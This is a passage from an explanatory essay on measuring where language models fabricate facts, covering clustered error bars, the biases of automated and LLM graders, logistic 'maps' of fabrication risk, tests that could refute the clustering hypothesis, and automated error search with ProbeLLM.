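Asking about each of the 200 critical lures ten times produces 2,000 answers about only 200 squads. Treating the answers as 2,000 independent observations would give the 24% acceptance rate a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. That margin is too narrow, because a model that accepts Makélélé once will probably accept him again.

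The standard correction divides the number of answers by a quantity called the design effect:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of answers and m is the number per squad. ρ measures how alike the answers about one squad are, from 0 if they are no more alike than answers about different squads to 1 if they are always identical. If ρ is 0.6, the 2,000 answers give as much information as 2,000/6.4, or about 312, independent answers, and the margin grows to 4.7 points. If the model always gives the same answer about a squad, ρ is 1 and the equivalent number falls to 200.

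*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the correction can be large. On DROP, a test with many questions about each reading passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

More repetitions help only up to a point. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking 50 questions ten times each gives a standard error of about 4.5 points, while asking 200 questions twice each gives about 2.9 points with 400 answers instead of 500. An experimenter with a fixed budget will usually gain more by adding squads than by repeating questions more often.

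Squads can also overlap. France's 1998 and 2002 squads share many players, so a model's errors on them may have the same cause. Grouping the results by country would account for this, but 200 squads from 12 countries would give only 12 groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum for such calculations to be reliable.

A practical way to estimate the uncertainty in d′ is to draw 200 squads at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. The experimenter does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With one answer per question and no overlap between squads, the range for the d′ of 1.55 would be roughly 1.3 to 1.8.

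Studies should publish counts of squads as well as answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a safety test in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Readers can calculate the share of prompts from those figures, but not the share of responses.

### Can a program grade the answers?

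A test with thousands of answers needs some automatic grading, but a simple program can make a lure effect appear where none exists. shubhamg's program treated whichever name appeared first in a reply as the model's answer. It counted models that opened by mentioning the Lexow Committee as having named Lexow, the investigator, as the criminal, and it counted models that repeated a false name to correct it as having agreed with it. About ten such mistakes briefly looked like discoveries, and the ones shubhamg describes from before the Sonnet 5 tests all favoured the hypothesis.

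Another language model can read replies more intelligently, but its own beliefs can affect its grades. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a reply to grade. They sometimes replaced the true reference with a false one and still told the model to grade by it. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by marking every reply wrong. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

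The problem was worse when the false reference was a famous person and almost disappeared when the false reference matched the answer the grader would have given itself. In a lure test the reference is correct, but the grader may be wrong about the squad. A grader that would put Makélélé in the 1998 World Cup squad might fail to mark him as a false entry.

If the grader missed a quarter of the accepted critical lures and graded everything else correctly, the measured rate would fall from 24% to 18%. Averaging several graders wouldn't help if they shared the belief. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about graders that rely only on a reference, since they all tend to mark down correct answers it leaves out.

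A safer method is to have the grading model extract only the claims in the reply, such as "Makélélé: yes", without telling it which names are lures. An ordinary program can then compare the claims with the official squad list, allowing for different spellings.

People should read a sample of replies for each kind of name, and every surprising result. The model's rare errors need particular care because grading mistakes can distort their rates the most. If the grader misread 1% of "no" answers as "yes", acceptance of critical lures would rise only from 24% to 25%, but acceptance of unrelated players would double.

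### From scores to a map

A map gives a predicted fabrication rate for each relation, such as a person's birthplace, in each domain and at each level of association. *FactNet* (2026) has a simpler version that breaks down GPT-4o's errors by type of fact and by language. Among questions the model answered, the error rate ranged from 22.4% in one group of languages to 44.1% in another. In 28% of the errors, the model gave the wrong date, such as a date of death instead of a date of birth. An experimenter could specify that kind of lure in advance, but the study sorted the errors only after collecting them.

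A logistic model can turn the results of many lure tests into predictions:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂F + β₃R

p is the probability of a fabrication. A is the strength of the association with the tempting wrong answer, F is the fame of the subject, and R is the relation's linearity, meaning how well one simple rule gives the answer for any subject. Each predictor is 0 for an average question and 1 for a question one standard deviation above average. The experimenter estimates the four β values from the data.

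Suppose they are −2.5, 0.8, −0.9 and 0.5. Raising the association by one standard deviation then multiplies the odds of a fabrication by e^0.8, or about 2.2. With each predictor set one standard deviation above or below average, the model gives this small map:

| Question | Weak association | Strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a little-known landmark | 13% | 43% |
| Chief executive of a little-known company | 5% | 21% |
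| Country of a famous landmark | 2% | 11% |
| Chief executive of a famous company | 1% | 4% |

A strong association might come from the French-sounding name of a landmark building in Belgium, or from a company founder who is much better known than the current chief executive.

The map doesn't show which false answer to expect. To predict that, the experimenter also needs to estimate the probability that a fabrication names the tempting answer. If a question about a little-known landmark has a 43% chance of producing a fabrication, and 60% of such fabrications name the tempting country, the model should give that country as a false answer about 26% of the time.

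Questions about the same relation or domain may go wrong for reasons the three predictors don't capture. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models, which can give each group its own adjustment and estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Here, a mixed model would include a term for each relation and each domain.

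Linearity is the least certain predictor. Lu and colleagues found that it remained related to fabrication after they controlled for question length and how real the invented names looked, with partial correlations of 0.67 to 0.70. But they could not measure how often each relation appeared in the training data. Asking more questions about the same 15 relations also wouldn't make the estimate of β₃ much more reliable.

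Calculating linearity requires a model's internal vectors, which developers of the leading models don't provide. An experimenter could use the linearity value from an open model or replace linearity with the effective number of answers.

### Testing the map on new questions

Any model with enough predictors can fit the data used to build it, so the important test is whether the map predicts errors on new, ordinary questions better than fame alone does. These questions should be sampled from what people ask, including questions with no obvious lure, and some should concern relations and domains that the map hasn't covered. The experimenter also has to fix a rule for calculating association before seeing the answers.

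According to ExecutiveGov, Keller and colleagues draw a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on a wider population of similar ones. NIST, the US standards agency that published their report, notes that evaluators often average scores without making clear which they mean. A map is meant to describe the wider population, so success on the original squads isn't enough.

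Suppose a model fabricates answers to 60 of 1,000 ordinary questions, and a reviewer has time to check 100 answers. Checking at random would find about six fabrications. Checking the answers about the least famous subjects might find 20, and checking those with the highest predicted fabrication rates on the map might find 27.

Even that result would be inconclusive. If the map identified 12 fabrications that fame did not, and fame identified five that the map did not, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. With five times as many questions and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 25, which chance would almost never produce.

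The comparison should also include how famous the tempting answer is, because strongly associated wrong answers tend to be famous, and that alone might explain the map's success.

### What would refute the clustering hypothesis?

The three hypotheses about where fabrications fall predict different results:

| Measure | Fabrications cluster on the typical answer | Fabrications are only of the right type | Fabrications scatter |
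|---|---|---|---|
| Critical and weaker lures of equal fame | The model accepts more critical lures | About equal | About equal |
| False entries in lists | The critical lure exceeds the share that fame predicts | Plausible players appear in proportion to fame | No name appears much more often than others |
| Conflict items and matched controls | More errors on conflict items | About equal | About equal |
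| Association on new questions | Improves predictions | Adds nothing to fame | Adds nothing to fame |

The clustering hypothesis would be wrong for a model and a kind of question if association made no useful difference on any of the four measures. If association made no useful difference on just one measure, the hypothesis would apply more narrowly. For example, a model might accept Makélélé when asked about him, but list false names in proportion to their fame. Association would then affect recognition without explaining which names the model invents by itself.

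A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute the hypothesis. If a model accepts 24% of critical lures and 20% of equally famous weaker ones, with a margin of error of eight points on the difference, the true difference could be zero or as large as 12 points. The experimenter should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, perhaps three points. The hypothesis fails if the whole range of likely values lies below that threshold.

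The lure also has to stay fixed once the answers are in. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Jerry with Elaine or Kramer, and never with George, shubhamg concluded that each model has its own preferred wrong version. That may be true, but if any repeated wrong answer can count as a model's preferred version, no repeated error could contradict the hypothesis. An experimenter who suspects that Elaine is the better lure for this model can test that by predicting Elaine as the wrong answer on new questions about the series.

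### Letting a program search for errors

A program can write questions, find the ones a model gets wrong and concentrate on similar ones, instead of relying on lures built by hand. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, starting from questions in five existing benchmarks.

At each step the program chooses between two strategies. One writes a question on a topic unlike those it has already tried, and the other makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. To choose which earlier question to build on, the program calculates

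priority = E/N + β √(ln M / N)

N is the number of new questions the program has already made from that earlier question, and E is the number of those that the model got wrong. M is the corresponding total one level up in the search, and β sets the weight given to exploration. The first term favours earlier questions that have often led to wrong answers, and the second favours those that the program has seldom used.

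A language model with web search and a programming tool writes each question and checks the reference answer. Another program then groups similar errors. A language model describes each group by comparing errors at the group's edge with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. These questions are like matched controls, except that the program finds them after the error.

With 100 questions per benchmark, or 500 for each tested model, the search found more groups of errors than the benchmarks did:

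| Model | Groups found in existing benchmarks | Groups found by ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

The average cost stayed below $0.10 per question, so searching for one model's errors costs less than $50. The lure test costs roughly $360 for 16,000 answers. Each answer is cheaper because a fixed template supplies the questions, but people have to choose and check the squads.

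Huang and colleagues' program can also discover weaknesses that nobody thought to test, including errors in programming and reasoning. But unlike a lure test, it doesn't specify the wrong answer beforehand or vary the strength of an association, so finding a group of errors about football squads wouldn't show that association caused them. The search would be useful for suggesting subjects for a lure test.

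Some of its findings may also be spurious. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of cases did not fit any group. People who reviewed a sample judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so some apparent errors may have been correct answers. This matters more for strong models, which make fewer real errors.

The results also show that each model needs its own map, since a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.2, from 2025. Under the same kind of search, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75% of the questions wrong, and its errors formed 16 groups. GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong, and its errors formed five groups, one of which concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. GPT-5.2 may have fewer groups partly because it made fewer errors.

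Developers can also use a map to remove the errors it shows. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of failed and correctly answered questions, performance improved on error-prone questions and stayed about the same on general ones. After such training, a reviewer using the old map would be checking places where the model no longer fails. Changing the amount of reasoning or the standing instructions could also make a map outdated, so it should list the settings as well as the model.

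The error rates from a search don't apply to ordinary use, because the program looks for questions that the model will get wrong. They also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did.

A map of lures can't show how often a model fabricates in ordinary use, for the same reason that a test made only of conflict items can't. To estimate that rate for a travel company's chatbot, someone would have to sample customers' questions and check the chatbot's answers.
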